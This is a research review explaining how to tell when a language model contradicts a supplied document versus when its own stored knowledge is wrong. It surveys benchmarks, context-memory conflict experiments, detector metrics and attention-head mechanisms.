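# Detecting When a Language Model Contradicts Its Documents and When Its Own Knowledge Is Wrong

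## How does contradicting a document differ from being wrong?

A large language model draws on two sources of information when it writes. The first is its parametric knowledge, or memory, which is the information that training stored in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. The second is its context, which is all the text it is given for a task, such as instructions, a contract or search results. Many products rely on the context through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches passages that look relevant to the user's question and the software adds them to the context before the model answers. Errors can involve either source, and the usual term, "hallucination", covers both kinds.

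A model can contradict a document and still be factually correct, as in an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025). A document gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model learned 1998 in training and answers 1998. That answer is correct about Google but misreports the document. A user who wanted the document's date, perhaps to check the document for mistakes, would get a wrong answer that looks right.

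Two words keep the judgements separate. An answer is faithful if the supplied context supports it, whether or not the context is true. It is factual if it is true of the world, whatever the context contains. Since these are separate questions, there are four combinations:

| The document's date | The model's answer | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1998 | Yes | Yes |
| 2001 | 2001 | Yes | No |
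| 2001 | 1998 | No | Yes |
| 2001 | 2004 | No | No |

Checking the answer against the document will miss the error in the second row, because the false answer agrees with the document. In the third row, the answer is true but contradicts the document, so checking it against an encyclopedia will miss the contradiction. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, gives an example of the third row in which a document places the latest Summer Olympics in Cape Town. Asked where the 2024 games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the fourth row, in which the source says US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says they approved it in 2021.

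Hajji and colleagues object to the terms "faithful" and "factual" because, they argue, a factually correct answer then automatically counts as faithful, even when it contradicts the context. That objection would be fair if the terms were two ends of a single scale, but not if we ask separately whether an answer agrees with the context and whether it is true. Their own example requires both questions, since the answer is true but contradicts the context.

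Judging whether an answer is faithful to a document requires only the document and the answer. Judging whether it is factual requires access to the truth, which Bang and colleagues point out can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. They add a third standard, consistency with the model's training data. If a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is out of date but consistent with that data, so they don't call it a hallucination. Outsiders can rarely apply this standard directly. Weng (2024), in *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs*, notes that searching the training data for conflicts with every output is impractical. HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, so in practice a test of consistency with training data looks much like a test of factual recall.

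### Contradictions, additions and missing answers

"Unfaithful" is too broad a label for work on detectors, because an unfaithful answer may either contradict the document or add something the document doesn't mention. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two in a corpus of 17,790 responses from six models, in which human annotators marked every unsupported stretch of text. In one contradiction from the corpus, the document recommends 3D ultrasound scans between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks, but the model's answer says the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks. The model seems to have merged the two ranges, and nothing here suggests that a stored fact overrode the text, so a contradiction does not prove that the model used its own knowledge instead of the document.

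Additions raise a different difficulty because many of them are true. A model may supply a local officer's name that the source omits, or claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. Niu and colleagues count such details as hallucinations even when they may be correct, but tag those separately. They do so because models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their memory goes out of date. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, however, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) would in principle accept an addition that is true and improves the summary. For instance, one summariser correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although the article omitted the year.

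Maynez and colleagues' annotators, though, read five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles and found unsupported content in more than 70% of the summaries. Over 90% of these additions were erroneous. A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, reported that much of the hallucinated content in summaries was consistent with world knowledge. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Maynez and colleagues had already seen the highest share of true additions in models with general pretraining, so the proportion depends on how much the model has learned. Both studies are old, and neither result should be assumed to hold for current systems. They still support the weaker point that an unsupported claim may well be true.

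Additions are also much more common than contradictions, so a detector can score well overall while missing most contradictions. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) tests a detector on RAGTruth's question-answering and news-summary material. In the question-answering part, additions made up 28,986 of the hallucinated characters analysed and contradictions only 2,349, a ratio of about twelve to one. The detector hides each word of an answer in turn and has a small language model try to match the gap to something in the document. A poor match counts as a sign of hallucination. On question answering, the detector caught 82.7% of all hallucinated text but only 14.0% of the contradictions. Over both tasks, it caught 75.8% of obvious additions and 82.9% of subtle ones, but only 15.8% of obvious contradictions and 18.3% of subtle ones.

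The detector probably misses contradictions because they resemble the text they contradict. In one example, the source describes a pharmacists' association that opposes laws either requiring or prohibiting its members' participation in executions, but in the answer the association urged laws prohibiting it. The detector matched "urged" to the source's wording with a confidence of 0.787, above the cut-off of 0.68, so it did not flag the contradiction. A reader who sees only an overall "hallucination" score can't tell that the detector misses most contradictions.

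A model can also fail by answering a question when the document does not contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer exists given the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The context does not have to be true, so the document that wrongly dates Google's founding to 2001 is sufficient. When the context was insufficient, the leading models of 2024 often answered wrongly instead of declining, but they also answered correctly in 35–62% of cases. Some of those correct answers came from memory, although the pattern persisted after the researchers removed questions that the models could answer without a document.

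Researchers disagree about what a model should do when the document is wrong. Hajji and colleagues hold that it must stick to the context even if its own knowledge is correct, and they test this with altered passages from FaithEval, a benchmark of misleading and self-contradictory texts. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses a very similar manipulation but treats abstaining as the right response. It replaces the correct answer in a retrieved passage with a plausible wrong one and hides the passage among four others that contain no answer. If the altered passage says Google was founded in 2001, a model that answers 2001 passes the first test and fails the second. The better standard depends on whether the user asks "When was Google founded, according to this filing?" or just "When was Google founded?", and many benchmarks do not make clear which kind of question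 the model is meant to answer.

### Why "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" cause confusion

Much of the literature sorts hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, but the meanings of these terms have shifted. Older work on summarisation defines both relative to the source document. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it brings in material from outside it. Ji and colleagues made the definitions more precise. In their version, intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it.

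By 2024 Weng was using "extrinsic" for output that isn't grounded in the training data, and contrasting it with "in-context hallucination". Bang and colleagues then made the change explicit in HalluLens, where "intrinsic" covers any inconsistency with the input, including claims the input does not support, and "extrinsic" means inconsistent with the training data. Ji and colleagues' example of an "extrinsic" hallucination is a summary which adds that China has begun vaccine trials when the article never mentions China. Under the newer definition this is intrinsic, because the input does not support the claim. But HalluLens also describes extrinsic hallucinations as ones the input can neither support nor refute, which would make the same claim extrinsic.

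The older sense of "extrinsic" is still in use alongside the newer one. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses the term for content that nobody can verify against the source. Hajji and colleagues use the training-data sense and credit it to the 2022 survey, which defined the term differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends "intrinsic" to a miscount of the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" because the answer contradicts the prompt, even though no document is involved.

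The word "hallucination" is also used inconsistently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and sorted them by how they defined the word. Thirty-six defined it as any factual error, 32 as a confident factual error, 19 as output unfaithful to a source, and 4 as output that is logically inconsistent with itself. A "hallucination detector" has therefore most likely been tested on false answers and not on departures from a document. The sorting is itself debatable, since the review files HalluLens under "any factual error" although HalluLens explicitly distinguishes hallucination from factual error.

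Kim and colleagues propose reserving the word for confident incorrectness, and they experiment only on closed-book questions. Their definition is sensible for errors of memory, but it excludes the founding-date case because the answer, 1998, is correct.

In the rest of this report, a contradiction is a claim that goes against the given context, and an addition is a claim that the context neither supports nor refutes. An unsupported answer to an unanswerable question is a special case of addition, listed separately because the model should have declined to answer. A memory error is a false answer drawn from the model's parametric knowledge. A context-memory conflict occurs when the context supports one answer and the model's memory supports another. The conflict exists whichever answer the model gives, so it is not in itself an error.

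### What detectors read, and how researchers score them

Many detectors examine a model's internal parts, which this paragraph defines. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them in two steps. First, attention heads move information between tokens. A head working on the latest token assigns a weight to each earlier token and brings in a weighted blend of their contents. This is how a date in a document can reach the answer. Then a feed-forward layer transforms each token's list separately. Researchers look for stored facts in these feed-forward layers, among other places. The list of numbers for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. The transformers that Maynez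 and colleagues studied had 12 layers, 12 attention heads and 768 numbers in each hidden state. Today's models are far larger but have the same basic parts.

After the last layer the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into output probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. For an input x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, …, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

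p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose that after "Google was founded in" the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to 1998 and 0.08 to 2001 (treating each year as one token). The input x includes the document, so the 0.90 reflects both the document and the model's memory, and we can't tell from the number how much each contributed. Some detectors use these probabilities directly. Others compare several sampled answers. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

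A probe uses the hidden states instead. It is a small classifier, often one that computes a score σ(w·h + b) from a hidden state h, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. To build one, researchers collect a few thousand answers with labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, fit w and b to the labels, and test the probe on answers not used for fitting. Success on this test shows that the hidden state carries information about the label, but not that the model uses that information. A probe fitted to closed-book mistakes may not detect contradictions, so researchers have to test for that separately. Hajji and colleagues warn that such detectors do well on familiar benchmarks but depend on the dataset that supplied their labels.

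Detectors are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that an error receives a higher score than a non-error (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

An overall AUROC can hide a detector's failure on one type of error. Suppose a detector gives three bad answers scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and four good answers scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one bad and one good answer. The bad answers at 0.9 and 0.8 each outrank all four good ones, and the one at 0.2 outranks only one, so the detector orders 9 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. If the first two bad answers are memory errors and the third is a contradiction, the AUROC is 8/8, or 1.0, on the memory errors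 alone and 1/4, or 0.25, on the contradiction alone. The contradiction result is worse than guessing because that answer scores lower than three of the four good ones.

AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the errors are. A detector might catch 80% of contradictions and wrongly flag 10% of good answers. If 1% of answers contain a contradiction, then out of 1,000 answers it will flag 8 of the 10 bad ones and 99 of the 990 good ones, so about 93% of its flags will be false.

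## When a document and memory disagree, which does the model follow?

Researchers study this question by creating conflicts on purpose. They first ask a model something closed-book, meaning with no document supplied, and record its answer. Suppose it dates Google's founding to 1998. They then ask again with a passage that gives 2001, and count how often each year comes back. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, turned the count into a memorisation ratio:

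memorisation ratio = memory answers ÷ (memory answers + passage answers)

If 100 questions produce 20 answers that match memory, 60 that match the passage and 20 that match neither, the ratio is 20/80, or 25%. It leaves out the answers that match neither, which are common in some experiments. The experiments here all concern facts, but an agent's habits of tool use can conflict in a similar way with the tools its developers supply.

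### Swapped names and invented passages

Longpre and colleagues created their conflicts by entity substitution. Their software takes the person, date, number, organisation or place that answers a question and replaces every mention of it in the passage with another, usually of the same type. In one altered passage the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917, but a model asked whom the US fought in the First World War still answers Germany. Many of the passages came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. Researchers call the altered set NQ-Swap, and it holds about 4,000 items according to *AdaCAD* (2024), which proposes a method for balancing document and memory.

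Most of the tests used T5, an early language model that the researchers trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. After training on Natural Questions, T5 seldom gave the altered passage's answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, or up to 75% when its training questions came from news articles instead. Many other answers matched neither. Larger versions relied more on memory. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

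Much of this reliance on memory came from questions in T5's training data. The ratio was 29.5% on those questions but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared in training. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that T5 answered correctly with the original passage in view, but did not test whether it could answer them without a passage, so T5 may not have memorized any answers to the new questions. When the researchers added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell to 2.6%.

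Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapped names are simply easy to notice. One of their altered sentences calls London the capital of the USA and adds that it has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT, told to answer from that evidence, still answered Washington D.C. They therefore had ChatGPT write a fluent false passage from scratch, in four steps:

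1. The model under test answers closed-book (for instance, that Demis Hassabis is chief scientist of Google DeepMind) and writes a supporting passage.
2. The researchers choose a rival answer of the same type, such as Jeff Dean, and ChatGPT writes a passage supporting it.
3. A separate classifier checks that each passage really supports its answer.
4. The model answers again with its own passage in view. If its answer changes, the researchers drop the question, because the model did not hold the belief firmly.

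The model then chooses between its memory answer, the rival answer and "uncertain". The leading models of 2023 mostly kept to their memory answer when the passage had swapped names, but usually switched to the rival answer when the passage was fluent. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works listed in Wikidata, two fluent passages that contradicted the model's memory reduced the memorisation ratio to 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2. Since the same models behaved in both ways, the coherence of the passage must explain much of the difference.

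*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarizes the disagreement between the two papers by saying that models ignored the document about 47% of the time in the first and followed it about 96% of the time in the second. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result, since a ratio of 3.7% means that 96.3% of the counted answers followed the passages. The 47% is harder to justify, because Longpre and colleagues reported the much wider ranges given above. The closest figure in their paper is 47.5%, which is the share of 40 sampled "neither" answers that T5 had made up.

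Both results are now out of date. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chooses the passage's answer on 88% of NQ-Swap items and 98% of items from ConflictQA, the dataset that came out of Xie and colleagues' work. This model still follows fluent passages more often than passages with swapped names, but it usually follows both.

The two early papers also measured the models' confidence. Xie and colleagues took 1,000 cases in which Llama2-7B had adopted the false passage's answer. In 91.3% of them, the model gave that answer at least 95% of the total probability across the three options. On its training questions, T5 was often less confident with the altered passage than with the original, but this happened least often when it contradicted the passage from memory. Its confidence fell in 63% of those cases, compared with 87% of cases where its answer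 matched neither source. If altering the passage had no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

### The same conflict in different tasks

Both papers mostly tested one task, answering a question from a passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflict fixed and changed the task. They took questions with two or more acceptable answers from existing datasets and asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected another. Each passage agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if the model's answer is that a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction says that Mars's gravity made them, and the implausible one says that a dance party did.

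There were five tasks. In three of them the model had to copy out the sentence that answers the question, answer from the passage alone, or ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. The other two required both answers, either by combining one passage with memory or by comparing two opposing passages, as in ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. Sun and colleagues ran these on five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and the later revision of their paper also covers GPT-5.2. The scores for Qwen2.5-14B show the pattern:

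| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Use only the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Use only memory | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |

(The copying scores measure overlap with acceptable sentences. The others are percentages of correct answers.)

Conflict between the passage and memory does not reduce accuracy on copying. On the passage-only task, it lowers Qwen's accuracy by 17 points when the contradiction is plausible and 46 when it is implausible, so memory affects the answer even though the instructions exclude it. On the memory-only task, the passage also affects the answer despite the instructions, but there a plausible passage lowers accuracy more than an implausible one. GPT-5.2 shows the same pattern: its accuracy on the memory-only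 task falls from 89.2% to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and to 71.8% with an implausible one, while an implausible passage lowers its accuracy on the passage-only task by about 31 points. Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B differ on the passage-only task, where they are more accurate with implausible passages than with plausible ones.

Adding an explanation of why the passage's answer is right made Qwen follow the passage more in both tasks. This almost restored its passage-only score but severely lowered its memory-only score. Repeating the plain passage to the same length as the explained version improved the passage-only score about as much and lowered the memory-only score less.

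The models had the most trouble giving both answers. When the open models had to combine a plausible contradiction with their own belief, they selected exactly the two right options in at most 2.1% of cases. Their partial-credit scores were much higher, often 50 to 60, but a model gets 67 for naming only one of the two answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 when given two opposing passages, one of them a plausible contradiction, and 66.6 when the contradiction was implausible.

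Sun and colleagues also found the problem in their own evaluation. Many benchmarks use a language model as a judge to decide whether another model's answer matches a reference answer. In one test item, the passage says that people can treat most sudden toothaches at home, and then recommends sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer to "Can you treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist?" was "Yes". A model repeated the passage, which amounts to yes, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Over 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.90. The sample is small, and some disagreements may not come from the judge's memory, but the toothache case shows that a judge can mark down an answer for being faithful to a false document. Sun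 and colleagues suspect that stronger judges could be worse, because GPT-5.2 was so easily swayed on the memory-only task, but they did not test it as a judge.

### What tips the balance

Jeripity Venkata tries to organize such results into three regimes. When a model is given only a document, the framework predicts that the document's coherence matters most. When the model has already stated its own answer, how well it knows the fact should matter most. When the instruction names the source to use, the instruction should outweigh everything else.

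The tests used 450 PopQA questions and, as the document, a single false sentence such as one naming the wrong director of a film. For the instruction test, 100 questions were enough. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence:

| Model | Sentence alone | After stating its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
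| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. The instruction affected the results more than anything else in the study, although DeepSeek and Llama often failed to obey it.

Strength of memory mattered mainly when a model had already given its answer earlier in the conversation. Claude then followed the false sentence on 95.3% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.7% of those about famous ones, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. Llama's rates were 84.6% and 53.8%, while Gemini's barely changed. GPT-5.5's rate dropped to 84.0% only when its answer appeared as an earlier turn in the conversation. When a single message instead quoted its answer after "You said", it still followed the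 false sentence 98.2% of the time.

The framework's prediction about coherence rests on the older papers, because Jeripity Venkata did not vary the coherence of the documents. Without documents, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so the "memory" was often a wrong guess. Whether the memory was correct seems to matter, at least for Llama, which abandoned 83.0% of its wrong answers and 56.6% of its correct ones in the single-message version.

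The instruction result is also in tension with *Task Matters*. When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6.1% of the time, yet in *Task Matters* GPT-5.2 got only 33.7% right under a similar instruction. The newer model may be better at this, but the experiments differ in other ways too. Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned that the document might contain errors and supplied one bare sentence. Sun and colleagues supplied realistic passages on questions where the sources themselves disagree, so there is less reason for a model to keep its own answer. An instruction that stops a model from following a crude false sentence may have little effect when the passage sounds reasonable.

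*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested wording much more widely, on 31 open models. Its basic prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital of Poland. Across 218 countries and five other kinds of fact, larger models tended to give the memory answer more often, partly because small models often did not know the facts. Several could not name a single book's author even with no conflict in the prompt. In 17 of the 31 models, memory answers were more common for more frequently mentioned countries, but this effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Training after pretraining also had no consistent effect. It made memory answers 12.7 percentage points rarer in the Qwen3 family and 20.9 points more common in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

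Phrasing had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt ended in a plain question, but gave it 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of [country] is". These were raw text-completion prompts without the formatting that chat models normally receive, so the exact figures should not be applied to chatbots. They do show that one prompt template can't establish whether a model is "stubborn". Some attention heads seem to favour the context and others memory, but any account of them has to allow for such large effects of phrasing.

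More evidence for one side usually makes a model more likely to follow that side. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the context more. On the Pythia models, stating the falsehood twice instead of once raised context answers to 85–97%. Xie and colleagues had seen the same effect with mixed evidence. GPT-4's memorisation ratio was 50.3% with one passage supporting memory and two against, and 91.0% with two supporting and one against. They call the preference for memory in such mixtures confirmation bias, a term that fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT. With one passage on each side, GPT-4 kept its memory answer 65.4% of the time and ChatGPT 43.0%. Order also mattered, with Llama2-7B's ratio rising from 33.3% when the passage supporting memory came first to 82.8% when it came second. *Rich Knowledge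 Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that 2–15% of memory answers survived even after the researchers had altered every passage.

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) cites evidence that the apparent authority of a source also affects whether a model follows it. Plausibility matters too. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They wrote false passages for 86 professional-level questions in health, psychology and economics that every model could answer reliably without a document. The models adopted the false answer in most cases on these questions and on ConflictQA, but not on FaithEval, whose claims are more obviously false. Only about a third of all responses mentioned any conflict. The psychology passages misled the models most and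 drew the fewest warnings. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their written reasoning than in the answer the user sees.

### When following the document is a mistake

In May 2024 a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham Van and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that both answers were faithful to their sources. The glue came from a joke in a forum thread and the rock from a satirical article. Documents can also go out of date, and so can memory. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's world champions. A model trained before the 2026 final has Argentina in memory, but it should follow a report that Spain won that final. If a newer model retrieves an article from 2023, it should follow its memory instead.

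No fixed policy suits every product, because some document collections are more accurate than the model's memory and others are less. Suppose a system earns 1 point for a true answer and −1 for a false one. If a share r of its documents is right, always following them earns an average of r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1 points per question. Always using memory that is right a share m of the time earns 2m − 1, so following the documents is better only when r is greater than m. If memory is right 60% of the time, following a company archive that is right 95% of the time should earn more than using memory (0.9 points against 0.2), but following forum posts that are right 40% of the time should earn less (−0.2 against 0.2).

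Pham Van and Tran prove a more general version, in which a system may also abstain for 0 points. A rule fixed in advance can be optimal for only some shares of reliable documents, while a system that knows the share can do at least as well at every share. Their experiments kept each question the same, changed only the supplied facts, and scored each method by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Methods that follow the context, or leave the choice to the model, scored 64 to 72 with correct facts and −57 to −74 with false ones.

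Detecting a disagreement between a document and the model's memory does not show which one is right. AdaCAD gives the context more weight the more the context changes the model's next-token probabilities. Pham Van and Tran found that when the context was wrong, this change was almost the same size whether Llama-3.1-8B's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On questions the model could answer correctly alone, a false context led to a wrong answer 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% without it. Their own system instead estimates how reliable each of the model's remembered facts is and lets the operator specify how often the documents are right. When given the true share of correct documents, it beat the best existing method at every mixture of right and wrong contexts, by up to 26 points, but it brought no improvement where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

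All of this scoring measures whether answers are true, which is the wrong test when the user only wants to know what a document says. Whether the model should follow the document depends on the task, so a detector that flags every departure from the document will also flag cases in which the model was right to depart.

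## How does the model settle the conflict internally?

Researchers studying models' hidden states have found two ways a fact can reach the output. The model can recall the fact from its weights or copy it from the context. Most of these experiments use prompts of a sentence or two and models much smaller than today's leading ones, so the details may not hold for longer prompts or larger models.

### Recall and copying

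Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced recall in two early open models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion weights, 28 layers). Each prompt names a subject and a relation and stops just before the attribute, as in "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts per model and kept only those that the model completed correctly. Recall happens in three steps:

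1. Early layers enrich the subject. At the last token of the subject's name, feed-forward layers add information that the model associates with it. When Geva and colleagues converted GPT-2's hidden state for "Iron Man" into vocabulary words, the top ones included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".
2. Attention in the middle and upper layers carries information to the last position in the prompt, first about the relation and then about the subject.
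3. Upper layers extract the attribute. Attention heads pick "Apple" out of everything that the model associates with Beats Music. This step overlaps with the second, since the heads often extract the attribute as they bring the subject's information across.

The evidence comes from disabling one part of the computation at a time. In GPT-2, cancelling the early feed-forward updates at the subject's last token reduced the share of subject-related words by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for cancelling the attention updates. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The extraction step does more than copy the word that the subject's hidden state favours most, since the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average just before that step.

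Where these steps happen seems to vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-style models, but finds that Qwen-based models hold factual associations more in their attention layers.

Copying from the context takes fewer steps than recalling a stored fact. An attention head at the last position gives a high weight to an earlier token and raises that token's score as the next output. Induction heads do this when a pattern repeats. If the context contains "iPhone was developed by Google" and later repeats "iPhone was developed by", they raise the score of "Google".

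The two routes can compete because each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. If x₀ is the starting hidden state at the last position, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of layer l, the final hidden state is

x_final = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + …

The model then multiplies this sum by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token. (It also rescales the sum first, which the example below ignores.) The score of a token is therefore a sum of contributions, and researchers can estimate how much each head or layer supplied. Suppose a document dates Google's founding to 2001, the model remembers 1998, and the two routes contribute as follows:

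| Contribution | Score for 1998 | Score for 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 5 | 0 |
| Copying | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 6 |

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of 2001 is e⁶ / (e⁵ + e⁶), or 0.73, and the probability of 1998 is 0.27. Without the document, 1998 would score 5 and 2001 would score 0, so the probability of 1998 would be 0.99.

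The model can also give the remembered answer without recalling it more strongly. If another head subtracts 2 from the score for 2001, the totals become 5 and 4 and the probabilities swap. The final probabilities depend only on the gap between the totals, so we can't tell from the output alone whether both signals were strong or both were weak. Recall and copying scores of 1 and 2 would give the same 0.73 as scores of 5 and 6.

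### Do some heads belong to one source?

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used this additivity to look for the attention heads responsible. They stated a false capital for a country and then asked the model for that country's capital, a test that Fouilhé and colleagues later repeated. Pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals gave 62,992 prompts. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, they calculated how much its output favoured the memorised capital over the stated one.

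One head in layer 15 stood out as a "memory head". Multiplying part of its output by −0.7 both reverses and weakens its effect. This single change raised the share of answers giving the stated capital from 26% to 86.2% and reduced the share giving the memorised one from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised memorised answers only to about 50%.

The head is more specialised than its name suggests. On CounterFact, a dataset that covers many kinds of fact, the same change made answers from the document and answers from memory both less common, so more answers matched neither source. The words that the head promotes most strongly are mostly geographical. The head may therefore specialise in recalling places, in which case weakening it would favour the document's answer only on questions about places.

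Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that attention heads can push a model towards its remembered answer without retrieving that answer. Their prompts take the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights, repeated the false word in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. Two heads accounted for about 70% of the attention output that opposed the false word. These heads gave most of their attention weight to "Google" and lowered its score, like the head that subtracts 2 in the example above, rather than attending to "iPhone" and retrieving "Apple". Multiplying the weight on the false word by five in these two heads raised correct answers from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised them from 30% to 50%.

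Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in both models but found limits to them. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts concern vehicles or electronics, and many of the product names contain the answer, as "Nintendo DS Lite" does. In GPT-2 small, boosting the two heads made the true answer win in those two categories and in internet and telecom, but the false word still won in all the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, they could not find such specialised heads, and changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

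Rewording the prompt worked as well as changing the attention heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the repeated sentence into a question, GPT-2 small's share of true answers rose from 5.0% to 49.8%. Boosting the heads under the original wording raised it to 46.2%. The repeated sentence had encouraged copying, so the apparent conflict between knowledge and context was partly a tendency to finish a repeated phrase.

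Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, pose a more serious problem for the idea of fixed roles. Their dataset, ParaConflict, presents the same false fact either as a single sentence or as a coherent paragraph. Using questions about capitals, they switched off heads in Gemma-2b one at a time and recorded how much the probability of the context's answer changed. These are the four heads whose removal helped that answer most in the one-sentence version:

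| Head switched off | One-sentence conflict | Full-paragraph conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

When the context was one sentence, all four heads worked against it. When it was a paragraph, the last two heads supported it, and removing them made the memorised answer more likely. Both versions gave the same false capital, so a head's role also depends on the text around the fact.

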